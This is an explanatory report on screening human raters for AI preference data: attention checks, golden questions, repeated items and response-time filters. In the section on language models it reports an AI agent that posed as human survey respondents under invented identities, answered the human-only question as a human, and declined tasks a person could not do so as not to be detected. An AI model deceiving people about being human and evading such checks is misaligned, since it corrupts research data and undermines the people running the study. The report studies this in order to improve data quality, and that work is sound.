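The table shows how each kind could look in a survey and in a comparison of two AI answers. The examples in the last column are invented.

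| Kind | In a survey | In a comparison of two AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | "Select 'strongly disagree' on this line" | One answer breaks off and continues "this is a check, select the second answer" |
| Bogus item | "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" | After the choice: "I have read every book ever published on this topic" |
| Instructional manipulation check | A question about sports, with instructions to click the title | A sentence deep in the rating guidelines asks raters to click the heading of the next task and skip the comparison |
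| Comprehension check | A question about a story the respondent has just read | "Which answer recommends seeing a doctor?" |

Only the comprehension check requires the rater to have read the answers they are judging. A rater can notice every short instruction on the screen and still skip most of two 600-word answers.

A comprehension check can also screen a single comparison rather than a rater. Ai and colleagues checked each record separately. If a record passed the first check, they also compared the advertisement text the rater had submitted with the real sentence. They collected new answers for every record that failed. This is expensive in a large project, and someone has to write a new question for each pair unless one question works for all of them, as it did here.

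### What a failed check predicts

Oppenheimer and colleagues first gave their check on paper to three groups of Stanford University students. Of 336 undergraduates considering a major or minor in psychology, who therefore had some reason to take the task seriously, 17.5% failed. The failure rate was 28.7% among 87 students with no such plans, but 14.0% among 57 similar students who filled in the forms under supervision.

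They then tested whether people who failed the attention check also gave worse answers. They asked 213 participants at New York University to imagine lying on a hot beach while a companion offers to fetch a cold soda. Half read that the soda would come from a fancy resort and half from a run-down grocery store, and everyone stated the most they would pay. Earlier research had found that people offer more at the resort. The two versions differed by only a few words, which anyone skimming could easily miss.

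Of these participants, 46% failed a check later in the study. In the full sample, the source of the soda did not significantly affect the price people offered. Those who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered $2.43 for the resort's and $3.05 for the store's, but this difference was not significant, and their answers had about seven times the variance.

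This is good evidence that people who fail a check give noisier answers. The evidence that they missed the resort or the store altogether is weaker, because the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. But other results suggest those who failed were reading less. They finished in 153 seconds on average, compared with 191 for those who passed, and contradicted themselves more often on a personality questionnaire.

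On a nine-point scale, people who failed the attention check rated their own motivation at 5.5, and those who passed rated theirs at 5.6, so asking people how hard they had tried would not have identified those who failed.

In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check first and made people repeat it until they passed. Fifty of 144 people failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second try. Once they had passed, the 50 offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. Failing the check therefore seems to depend more on how carefully someone is working at the time than on what kind of person they are. A project that has already recruited and trained a rater may do better to warn them after a first failure than to remove them.

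A check near the start can also change how people approach the questions that follow. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate*, note that earlier experiments found such changes on reasoning tasks. Their own experiment used survey questions whose answers are known to shift with wording and context, and found no difference between placing the check before and after those questions. The experiment had at least an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one.

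Human baselines consist largely of reasoning questions, so a check before the test might raise the human score by making people more careful, while a check after the test can't affect their answers. Researchers comparing two baselines would need to know where the checks were. Preference comparisons share some features with both reasoning tasks and opinion surveys, so neither result establishes how an early check affects them.

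### Why failure rates vary so much

The 46% failure rate at New York University is far higher than the rates in recent AI studies. Four of the 424 people in Xu and colleagues' human baseline failed their attention checks, as did 29 of 1,000 in *Just Be Human*. The participants, their pay and the checks all differed. Finding an instruction buried in a paragraph takes more care than following one that stands alone. The same group of raters could fail at a high or low rate depending on the check, so a failure rate is not an estimate of how many are disengaged.

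Experience probably lowers it too. Most people who failed at first in the second soda experiment passed on their next try. Regular workers on Prolific have had far more practice, and those in Sehgal and colleagues' study had made well over a thousand submissions on average. Someone with that much experience can learn to look for the odd sentence that signals a check, slow down for it, and hurry through the rest.

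Attention checks with more answer options catch more raters who click at random. In a comparison of two answers, such a rater passes an instructed item half the time. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* removes people who fail two of three checks, which would keep half of these raters. If each item had four options, the same rule would keep only 16%.

More checks help catch random clickers, but a strict rule also removes some careful raters. Suppose careful raters fail 2% of checks and a project uses five checks with two options each. Removing anyone who makes a mistake would catch 97% of random clickers, but also remove nearly 10% of careful raters. Allowing one mistake would still catch 81% of random clickers and remove only 0.4% of careful raters. These figures assume that random clickers don't recognise the checks and that careful raters' mistakes are independent.

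The right threshold depends on the project. A project with several raters per comparison can tolerate more random clicks than one that trains a model on single judgments, because a majority vote removes some of the noise. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) includes recommendations for different levels of screening.

### Checks in AI data

The attention checks in Community Alignment, the preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, looked like ordinary comparisons. Raters normally chose among four plausible answers to a prompt, but in a check only one answer was relevant. For example, the prompt might ask for an essay for a high school science project, and the answers would be an essay, a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise.

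Every rater had to complete ten training tasks, and the project removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, so a rater who did only the required ten would have seen about one on average. Many raters may therefore never have had the chance to fail twice.

Under a second rule, each group of 500 raters could begin the main work only after the group as a whole had passed at least 85% of its attention tests. This is a fairly loose requirement. Someone who picks at random among four answers fails three-quarters of the tests, so a group could reach 85% even if one in five raters clicked at random, provided everyone else passed.

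In addition to using attention tests, the project required raters to explain their choices in writing, and auditors graded a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. At least 85% of the explanations had to be of medium or high quality before a group could move on. In the main phase, the project asked for explanations of 28% of choices and removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor ones, pasted them in, or seemed to be using AI.

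The finished dataset contains the work of 3,603 raters. The project's total of more than 350 removals covers all the checks together, so it does not show how many resulted from the attention tests. The written explanations probably revealed more about raters' judgment than the attention tests did, but raters had to write them in English so that the vendor could audit every country, which limited who could take part in Brazil or Italy.

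An attention check can also miss inattentive raters if its right answer is too predictable. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters judged whether AI-generated pictures were harmful. The researchers included five harmless pictures with harmless prompts as checks and expected the answer "Not at all harmful". A rater who gave that answer to every picture would have passed all five. The researchers therefore also flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, and inspected suspicious cases by hand. They treated some errors on the checks as reasonable, such as when a rater chose "Unsure" or left a comment explaining the choice.

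In preference data, if the right answer to every attention check is on the same side of the screen, a rater who always picks that side will pass them all. Randomising the position avoids this and takes no extra effort.

Many projects combine instructed items with other tests. In a dataset of offensive tweets described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), every batch of 40 questions included one instructed item, two repeated questions and two tweets with an agreed rating. The researchers dropped a batch if two or more of these five answers were wrong, so missing only the instructed item did not disqualify it. This rule removed 12% of their data. Repeated questions and items with known ratings test a rater's consistency and judgment more directly than instructed items, which test only reading.

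### The rater who passed and still disagreed

Passing an attention check can reveal little about a rater's judgment, as a study of hate speech on TikTok shows. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight German speakers on Prolific to label comments on political parties' accounts. They asked whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively.

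The eight raters first labelled 50 comments, with some instructed items mixed in as attention checks. Hakimi and colleagues excluded one rater for getting only two of three checks right, below the required 80%. A different rater, "Annotator_6", passed the checks but hardly agreed with the others on the second question, with an average *kappa* of 0.13.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

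kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. If both answer yes half the time, a kappa of 0.13 means they agree on about 57% of comments, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The six raters who stayed averaged 0.49 on the same question in the next round, or about 74% agreement under the same assumption.

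Hakimi and colleagues excluded Annotator_6 too, so a screen based only on attention checks would have kept a rater they judged unusable. But the low kappa could mean that the rater read just enough to notice the checks, misunderstood the second question, or sincerely held a different view of what counts as hostile. Fifty comments are also a small sample.

The question itself can cause disagreement. In an earlier pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten other people whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Their group kappa was only 0.175, and a project that had seen only this result might have blamed all ten raters. The researchers concluded from the comments that people disagreed about where criticising a policy becomes attacking a group, and split the task into two questions. Annotator_6 used this improved version, on which other people agreed moderately well, so a problem with this rater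 seems more likely.

The six remaining raters passed every attention check in the main round. Each would have seen about 33 checks at the planned rate of three per 100 comments. Even so, agreement on the second question varied widely between pairs of raters, with kappa ranging from 0.22 to 0.59 and averaging only 0.44.

### Language models pass almost every time

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an AI agent on 20 attention checks, most from published research on the subject. They included instructed items, reading-comprehension questions, a reasoning problem, and requests to promise to pay attention. The agent answered each check 300 times, with a different invented identity each time. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and answered 18 of the 20 checks correctly every time.

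The agent also made no errors on bogus items. It never claimed to have visited the moon, to know the name of every museum on Earth, or to live in a nonexistent town in Alabama. One item asked whether the respondent had been convicted of first-degree murder, which is rare but possible, so an honest person could fail it.

The ten errors are fewer than most groups of people would make. Suppose a project has 900 honest raters who fail 2% of checks and 100 agents that fail as rarely as Westwood's did, and it requires a perfect score on three checks. On average, it would exclude about 53 honest raters and less than one agent. The share of agents would rise slightly, from 10% to 10.5%.

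Attention checks catch disengaged people who skip text to save time and effort. Software can give a language model the whole question with almost no effort, so there is no comparable reason to skip any of it. The correct response is then either written in the question or common knowledge. Developers also train models to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so a chatbot by default follows the instructed items that test a person's willingness to comply.

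Harder checks of the same type are unlikely to help for long. A model can still read all of a longer paragraph with a better-hidden instruction, and much stronger models have since replaced o4-mini, the OpenAI model that Westwood's agent ran on. Harder checks would mainly cause more tired or hurried people to fail, because they take people more effort.

Westwood also tried questions meant to separate people from models directly. In one, he instructed humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models also answered as humans. He then set tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language or reciting the US Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks, as a person without the skill might.

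Rothschild and colleagues objected that a platform that tracks its members over time might still notice such an agent, but it would do so through its records, not the attention checks. The checks would add almost nothing against a capable agent, though they remain useful against crude bots that click without processing the text.

A person who uses a chatbot is a different case, because either the person or the chatbot could answer the check. A rater who reads the screen and asks the chatbot only about the hard comparisons will answer the check correctly. If the rater pastes in everything, the chatbot will probably answer it for them. The check is most likely to catch a rater who copies only the two AI answers into a chatbot, clicks whichever one it picks, and never looks at the surrounding instructions. That rater can miss an instruction placed outside the copied text. But any disengaged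 rater who didn't read the page would fail the same way, so the failed check doesn't show that a chatbot made the choice.

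## Golden questions and repeated items

A golden question is an ordinary-looking comparison whose right answer the project team already knows with high confidence. For example, raters might be told to choose the safer of two AI answers, where one explains how to bully a classmate and the other refuses. Unlike an instructed item, a golden question has no odd sentence for experienced raters to look out for, and answering it correctly takes some judgement.

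A repeated item is a comparison that the same rater sees twice. It doesn't need a right answer, because the project only checks whether the rater makes the same choice both times.

### Choosing golden questions with a reward model

Careful raters disagree about many comparisons. These make poor golden questions, because when careful raters split evenly between two answers, neither choice shows who was paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two criteria for golden questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The answers should be highly certain, and the questions should match the ordinary items in format and kind of content, so that raters treat both alike.

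The researchers use a reward model to find candidates for such pairs, so that experts don't have to read thousands. The gap between the model's scores for two answers, A and B, gives the probability that people prefer A. The model's certainty is the distance of this probability from 1/2, or |P(A preferred) − 1/2|. Equal scores give a certainty of 0, a probability of 80% gives 0.3, and the maximum is 0.5. The researchers rank all their pairs by certainty, keep those at the top, and ask experts to remove any whose preferred answer they would dispute.

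To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with the labels in six preference datasets. On most of them, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the labels for the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. Two other reward models gave similar results. However, the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the six datasets, came from GPT-4, not people. For another dataset, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which are easier than usual. Even with a 90% match, one label in ten differs from the model's choice, so the experts are still needed.

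### Ninety raters on Prolific

The researchers then compared golden questions with instructed items. They paid 90 people on Prolific to read nine pairs of answers to risky requests and choose the safer answer in each. Two of the pairs were checks. In the task description, the researchers promised a bonus of half the base payment only to people who got the checks right, and warned that the checks looked like the other questions.

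For 45 of the raters, the checks were two golden questions, the pairs that one reward model ranked as most certain and to which another model assigned probabilities above 99.99%. The other 45 raters saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. In one pair, the instruction was to pick an answer that explained how to make a former partner feel bad, although the other answer was plainly safer. A rater who weighed both answers but overlooked the instruction would have failed.

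Accuracy on the seven remaining pairs served as the measure of a rater's quality:

| Type of check | Raters who passed both | Raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at distinguishing good raters. This is plausible because a golden question calls for the same judgement as the real work, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The two gaps differ by only about four points, and even if half the raters in each version had failed, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about five points. The seven remaining pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment can't show whether passing a golden question predicts good judgement on pairs without a clear answer.

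The people who failed the golden questions were also right 81.1% of the time, much more often than the 50% expected from random clicking. If those who passed paid full attention, and those who failed guessed whenever they weren't paying attention, then those who failed paid attention to about three-quarters of the pairs, and removing them would throw away mostly careful work.

### Setting the pass mark

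Two golden questions are too few to judge an individual rater, since someone clicking at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens, or up to a hundred. With more questions, the project team has to decide how many mistakes to allow.

The table shows how often three kinds of rater would pass a set of ten two-way golden questions. The careful rater is right 95% of the time. The half-hearted rater reads half the pairs with the same care and guesses on the rest, so they are right 72.5% of the time.

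| Pass mark | Careful rater | Half-hearted rater | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 60% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 9 or more | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| 8 or more | 99% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 7 or more | 99.9% | 71% | 17% |

Requiring a perfect score would reject about 40% of careful raters. A pass mark of eight out of ten accepts about 99% of them and rejects most random clickers, but nearly half of the half-hearted raters also pass. Doubling the number of questions and setting the pass mark at 16 helps a little. Random clickers then pass only 0.6% of the time, but half-hearted raters still pass 32% of the time.

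Errors in the answer key also lower careful raters' scores. If the key is wrong for one golden question in ten, careful raters match it only 86% of the time, and the share who match at least eight answers out of ten falls from 99% to 85%.

These figures assume that raters don't adjust their effort to the pass mark. Liu and colleagues' main mathematical result is for raters who do. Raters who are almost sure of the bonus lose little by easing off, so they reduce their effort towards the pass mark. The uncertainty over who earns the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 would cut it by a factor of about 4.5. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially with n.

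Raising pay steadily with a rater's score on the checks may work better than paying a single bonus at a pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared a company that can only check samples of a rater's work with an ideal company that can observe effort directly. With steadily rising pay, the first company's disadvantage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples checked. It shrinks more slowly with a single bonus.

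### Repeated items

Golden questions cover only comparisons with clear answers. For the rest, experts could re-rate a sample of each rater's comparisons and measure how often they agree with the rater. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that this would take 100 to 500 comparisons per rater on three of the four datasets it examines, because people's preferences on most pairs were vague. A company with the budget for that much checking could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

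Liu and colleagues propose repeated items instead. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of comparisons and guesses on the others. Even attentive people waver, so on a share δ of the comparisons they attend to, the second choice is no better than a coin toss. The chance that a rater makes the same choice twice is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats 95% of choices and a random clicker repeats 50%, a gap of 45 points. On pairs where 80% of people prefer the same answer, the gap in agreement with an expert from the same population is only 18 points, because an attentive rater agrees 68% of the time and a random clicker 50%. By the paper's formulas, a project would need about six times as many expert checks as repeated items to measure a rater's attention equally well.

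This advantage depends on δ being small, and a later experiment suggests that it may not be. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

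If these raters were fully attentive both times, a rate of 68% means a δ of 0.64, and repeated items would be no more informative than the expert in the example above. The true δ is probably lower, because raters could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. In response, the researchers dropped comparisons instead of people, and trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 clearest preferences.

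A project that expects careful raters to repeat 95% of their choices could remove many good raters. If careful raters actually repeat 74% of their choices, a rule that flags anyone who repeats fewer than 14 out of 20 choices catches 94% of random clickers but also flags 25% of careful raters. It would be safer to measure how often trusted raters repeat their choices before setting a threshold.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that the rater doesn't answer from memory, or, better still, showing the repeat in a separate session. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

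### Raters with no opinion to repeat

A rater can also change an answer because they never had an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many gave almost unrelated answers. He called such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A person forms a *constructed preference* on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment, so it can change with the wording of the question.

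Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for identical or similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. For the median rater, they report rates of 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

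Some of these figures are too high. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks about pupils' personal details more broadly. The count of 240 includes about 106 observations in which the rater correctly scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher.

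The median of 56.4% for PRISM is also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. The median appears to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs that have similar prompts but not necessarily the same answer, and different answers to one question can deserve different scores.

A stricter count for PluriHarms gives 78 inconsistencies, or 11.6%. In 47 of them, a rater gave scores more than 30 points apart to two prompts with the same meaning. In the other 31, a rater scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

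The clearest evidence comes from 44 pairs of scores in PRISM where the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. All 44 differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Pairs | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
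| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

A measurement artifact here means a score that suggests the rater misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer. The researchers called the rating of the neutral answer about Kanye West a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

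There are only 44 cases, and they overlap, since the three scores for the greeting alone make three pairs. The groups also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could hold one about greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. Because they sorted only inconsistent pairs, the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

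### Do inconsistent raters change the majority?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. This part of their analysis doesn't use repeated items. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. They then split the raters into more and less consistent halves. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the cutoff for "harmful".

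According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is 11.3% and the combined 28 is 18.7%. The published figure therefore probably combines both comparisons, unless the analysis covered only about 91 prompts. If it combines them, filtering out inconsistent raters changed about one verdict in nine rather than nearly one in five.

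It is also unclear whether the filter kept the better raters. Li and colleagues varied how harmful their prompts were, so a rater who judges each request on its merits may give a wide range of scores within a theme, while one who reacts only to the theme looks consistent. The more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the filter also favours stricter people. Verdicts also flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues aimed to have 64% of the prompts at the middle three of eleven harm levels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

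### Could it just be inattention?

Inattentive raters could produce many of the same results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that the inconsistencies depend on wording and type of content, which random errors would not.

The entry test in PluriHarms is not very convincing evidence that its raters paid attention. All 202 candidates passed the test, which covered literacy and reading comprehension. Those who continued then answered 60 questions about themselves and scored 150 prompts, typically in 65 minutes, and many could have grown tired.

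The evidence that wording affected the scores is stronger. Only 5% of raters gave two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the two reactor prompts. Random clicking should have affected both pairs about equally. The average score also fell by 15 points from one reactor prompt to the other, and careless mistakes would not all shift scores in the same direction. Still, a tired rater can recognise a harmless question at a glance, so inattention may explain part of the difference between the pairs.

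Raters' demographics and their answers to psychological questionnaires did little to predict inconsistency. Raters in PluriHarms also varied gradually, with no separate group of bad ones. A project therefore can't solve the problem at recruitment, and changing the task may work better. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving greetings out of preference data, offering an "unsure" option, and asking separately about qualities such as accuracy. Repeated items also don't detect a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time.

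### Leaks and copied answers

Raters can learn which questions are golden by comparing the questions they were given, because a project gives the same golden questions to many people, while only one or a few may see each ordinary pair. Suppose every rater gets ten golden questions from a pool of 20, and each ordinary pair goes to a single rater. Two raters will have five golden questions in common on average, and any pair they have both seen must be golden. With a pool of 100, they would share only one on average. Liu and colleagues warn that small pools are vulnerable to such attacks. Repeated items are harder to leak because each rater can get different ones, but someone who keeps a record of their own choices can pass by copying them.

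Choosing golden questions with a reward model can also favour raters whose preferences match the model's scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models predicted people's clear preferences only 58.8% of the time, and they were much more likely than people to choose answers that used personal information. Experts can remove a golden question if they disagree with the model's choice. But they never see the pairs for which the model had low confidence, so the final set can still lean towards qualities that the model rewards.

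An AI-assisted rater should do well on golden questions, because they are the pairs on which a model's choice is most likely to match people's. Copying a model can also look like good work on less certain items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares people and models on text-labelling tasks from 14 studies, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. On the tasks where people agreed fairly well, their alpha with each other averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha with people between 0.47 and 0.64. On the harder tasks, people's alpha with each other fell to 0.28, while the same models' alpha with people was between 0.29 and 0.44.

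Raters who copy may agree with each other more than honest raters do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82.0% of comparisons, while human raters did so on 44.0%. Most of the extra disagreement between people involved ties, since they directly contradicted each other on only 10% of comparisons.

Repeated items have the same weakness. If a chatbot gives the same verdict 95% of the time when asked twice, a rater who copies its verdicts looks attentive. A strict threshold would keep this rater and remove honest raters who changed their minds.

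Golden questions and repeated items don't work on votes from ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and can't be made to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li suggest showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it 70% of the time seems attentive, and one who picks it 50% of the time seems to be choosing at random. The developer has to know the 70% rate in advance, and Cai and Li propose estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs. However, this check would wrongly flag users who prefer the weaker model's style, and it probably wouldn't catch users who ask another chatbot to choose.

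## Speeding and straight-lining filters

Unlike attention checks and golden questions, speeding and straight-lining filters need no extra items that take up raters' time, because they use the ordinary answers and their timestamps. A *speeding* filter flags people who answer faster than they could have read the material. A *straight-lining* filter flags people who give the same answer, or choose the same position on the screen, many times in a row. These filters require the project to save timestamps and the on-screen order of the options, which a standard preference record leaves out.

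### Setting a time limit

An absolute floor is a minimum response time based on the length of the text. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, allowed 300 milliseconds per word, or 200 words a minute. Suppose a rater compares two 250-word answers to a 50-word prompt. Reading all 550 words at that speed takes 165 seconds, so the floor would flag anyone who chose an answer in less time.

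That floor is too high for judging a single answer. Zhang and Conrad note that college students typically read at about 200 milliseconds per word, so a student could read everything in 110 seconds and still be flagged. The researchers used the floor to find people who fell below it more often than others. In a Dutch political survey with 5,523 respondents, the average respondent fell below it on 15 of the 54 questions they checked, and at least three-quarters did so on eight or more.

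A relative cut-off compares each rater's speed with that of the rest of the group. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), people judged the safety of chatbot conversations and took a median of 120 seconds over each. The researchers calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that time (60, 40 or 30 seconds). A relative cut-off adjusts to the task, so nobody has to guess a reading speed. But if many raters rush, the median falls and the cut-off falls with it, so the filter can miss rushed answers.

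Projects also have to choose between timing the whole task and timing each page. Total time can hide speeding. If a task has 20 comparisons that typically take three minutes each, a rater could spend 20 seconds on each of the first 19, leave the last one open over lunch, and still finish in the expected hour.

*Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird* (Leiner, 2019) proposes a speed index that can catch a rater who rushes through most of a survey but pauses for a long time on one page. For each page, the researcher divides the typical time by the rater's own time and caps the result at 3, then averages over all pages. An ordinary rater scores about 1, and Leiner recommends treating a record as suspicious at 2.0. A rater who rushes through 19 pages and leaves the 20th open over lunch scores 3 on each of the 19 and almost 0 on the last, for an average of 2.85. Because of the cap, someone who accidentally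 skips one of the 20 pages but does the rest at normal speed scores only 1.1.

Page timing adds more when people change pace during a survey. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the effects of removing "too fast" responses and respondents*, found considerable variation within individuals across nine online surveys, so they used both kinds of timing. Zhang and Conrad found that speeding was a fairly stable habit. In their study, 65% of the quarter of people who sped most in the first half of the survey were also in the top quarter in the second half.

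### When a fast choice is a good one

A careful rater doesn't always need to read both answers in full. If one of the 250-word answers refuses a harmless request in its first sentence, the rater might read the prompt, the other answer and 30 words of the refusal. That makes 330 words, which take 99 seconds at 300 milliseconds per word and 66 seconds at 200. Both times are far below the 165-second floor, even though the choice is probably right.

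de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read before choosing. They blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs, and 300 people on Prolific moved the mouse over the words to reveal them. The raters tended to skip the later parts of answers. The researchers accepted that someone might reasonably decide after seeing little of the text, for instance when one answer is far too wordy. They discarded only the trials in which a rater had viewed less than 10% of the words, which were 1.9% of the total.

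Raters in this study agreed less with one another when they read for longer, probably because those pairs were harder, so slow reading was not a sign of better judgement. They agreed more when they went back to reread an answer.

Psychologists explain fast choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that this model, with the times left out, gives the same formula for choices that reward models use. In its simplest version, if a rater picks the better answer with probability p, the average time spent deciding, as a share of the time for a toss-up, is

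(2p − 1) / (½ ln(p / (1 − p))).

When a rater has an 80% chance of picking the favored response in a pair, deciding takes 87% as long as for a toss-up. When the chance is 99%, it takes only 43% as long. A strict minimum response time can therefore remove the clearest comparisons and keep the ones raters were least sure about. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treat a fast choice as evidence of a strong preference and use it to train reward models. This could backfire if the data include disengaged raters, because their fast clicks would also count as strong preferences.

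A project could avoid most of these false alarms by basing the minimum time on the least a rater must read. For the 550-word comparison, this might be the prompt and the first 25 words of each answer, a total of 100 words, which would take 20 seconds at 200 milliseconds per word. A rater who repeatedly chooses in ten seconds has probably not read even that much.

Speed filters need even more caution when applied to human baselines. Leiner warns that completion time is not a valid sign of carelessness when questions ask for facts or knowledge, because experts answer them faster. A chemist who recognises a reaction at once could fall below the minimum time on the questions they answer correctly.

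### How well timing finds careless people

Leiner tested a speed index by asking some people to answer carelessly. In one experiment, 368 people filled in a questionnaire about stress while imagining that they only wanted to enter its prize draw, and about 850 others answered normally. The index flagged 87% of the careless group and about 6% of the others. An instructional manipulation check in the same questionnaire flagged 99% of the careless group but also 41% of the others. In another experiment, timing caught 86% of careless respondents, about the same as instructed items, while three bogus items caught 92%.

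The results were much worse when careless people were rare. Leiner also mixed 122 people told to answer carelessly with 10,580 who had answered normally. Flagging the fastest 122 caught only about 27% of the careless group, so nearly three-quarters of the people flagged came from the normal group. Some of those may also have been careless, since nobody had checked. Timing identified almost none of the people told to give plausible false answers, and it would probably also miss a rater who sabotages preference data by reading both answers and choosing the worse one.

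Zhang and Conrad had no careless group to compare with, so they checked whether speeders also straight-lined. The survey had eight grids, each a block of statements with the same answer options. Persistent speeders gave identical answers throughout 1.9 grids on average, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. More than 40% of respondents under 35 were persistent speeders, compared with fewer than 5% of those aged 65 or over. A strict minimum time would therefore remove mostly young people. But Zhang and Conrad found no sign that speeding was less harmful among them, so they saw no case for a different limit.

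Greszki and colleagues removed fast respondents from nine surveys and found that little changed. The distribution of answers stayed the same, and model coefficients moved by about one standard error on average. The researchers concluded that speeding mainly adds random noise, if it has any effect. If the same is true of preference data, removing fast raters would strengthen the preferences in the data without reversing them, as in Cai and Li's model of carelessness.

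A project can also warn people while they work. In six experiments described in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, respondents who answered too fast saw a message asking them to take their time. They sped less on later questions than people who got no message, and also straight-lined less. In paid rating work, however, a warning helps raters learn how fast is too fast, and some may just wait before clicking.

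### Runs of identical answers

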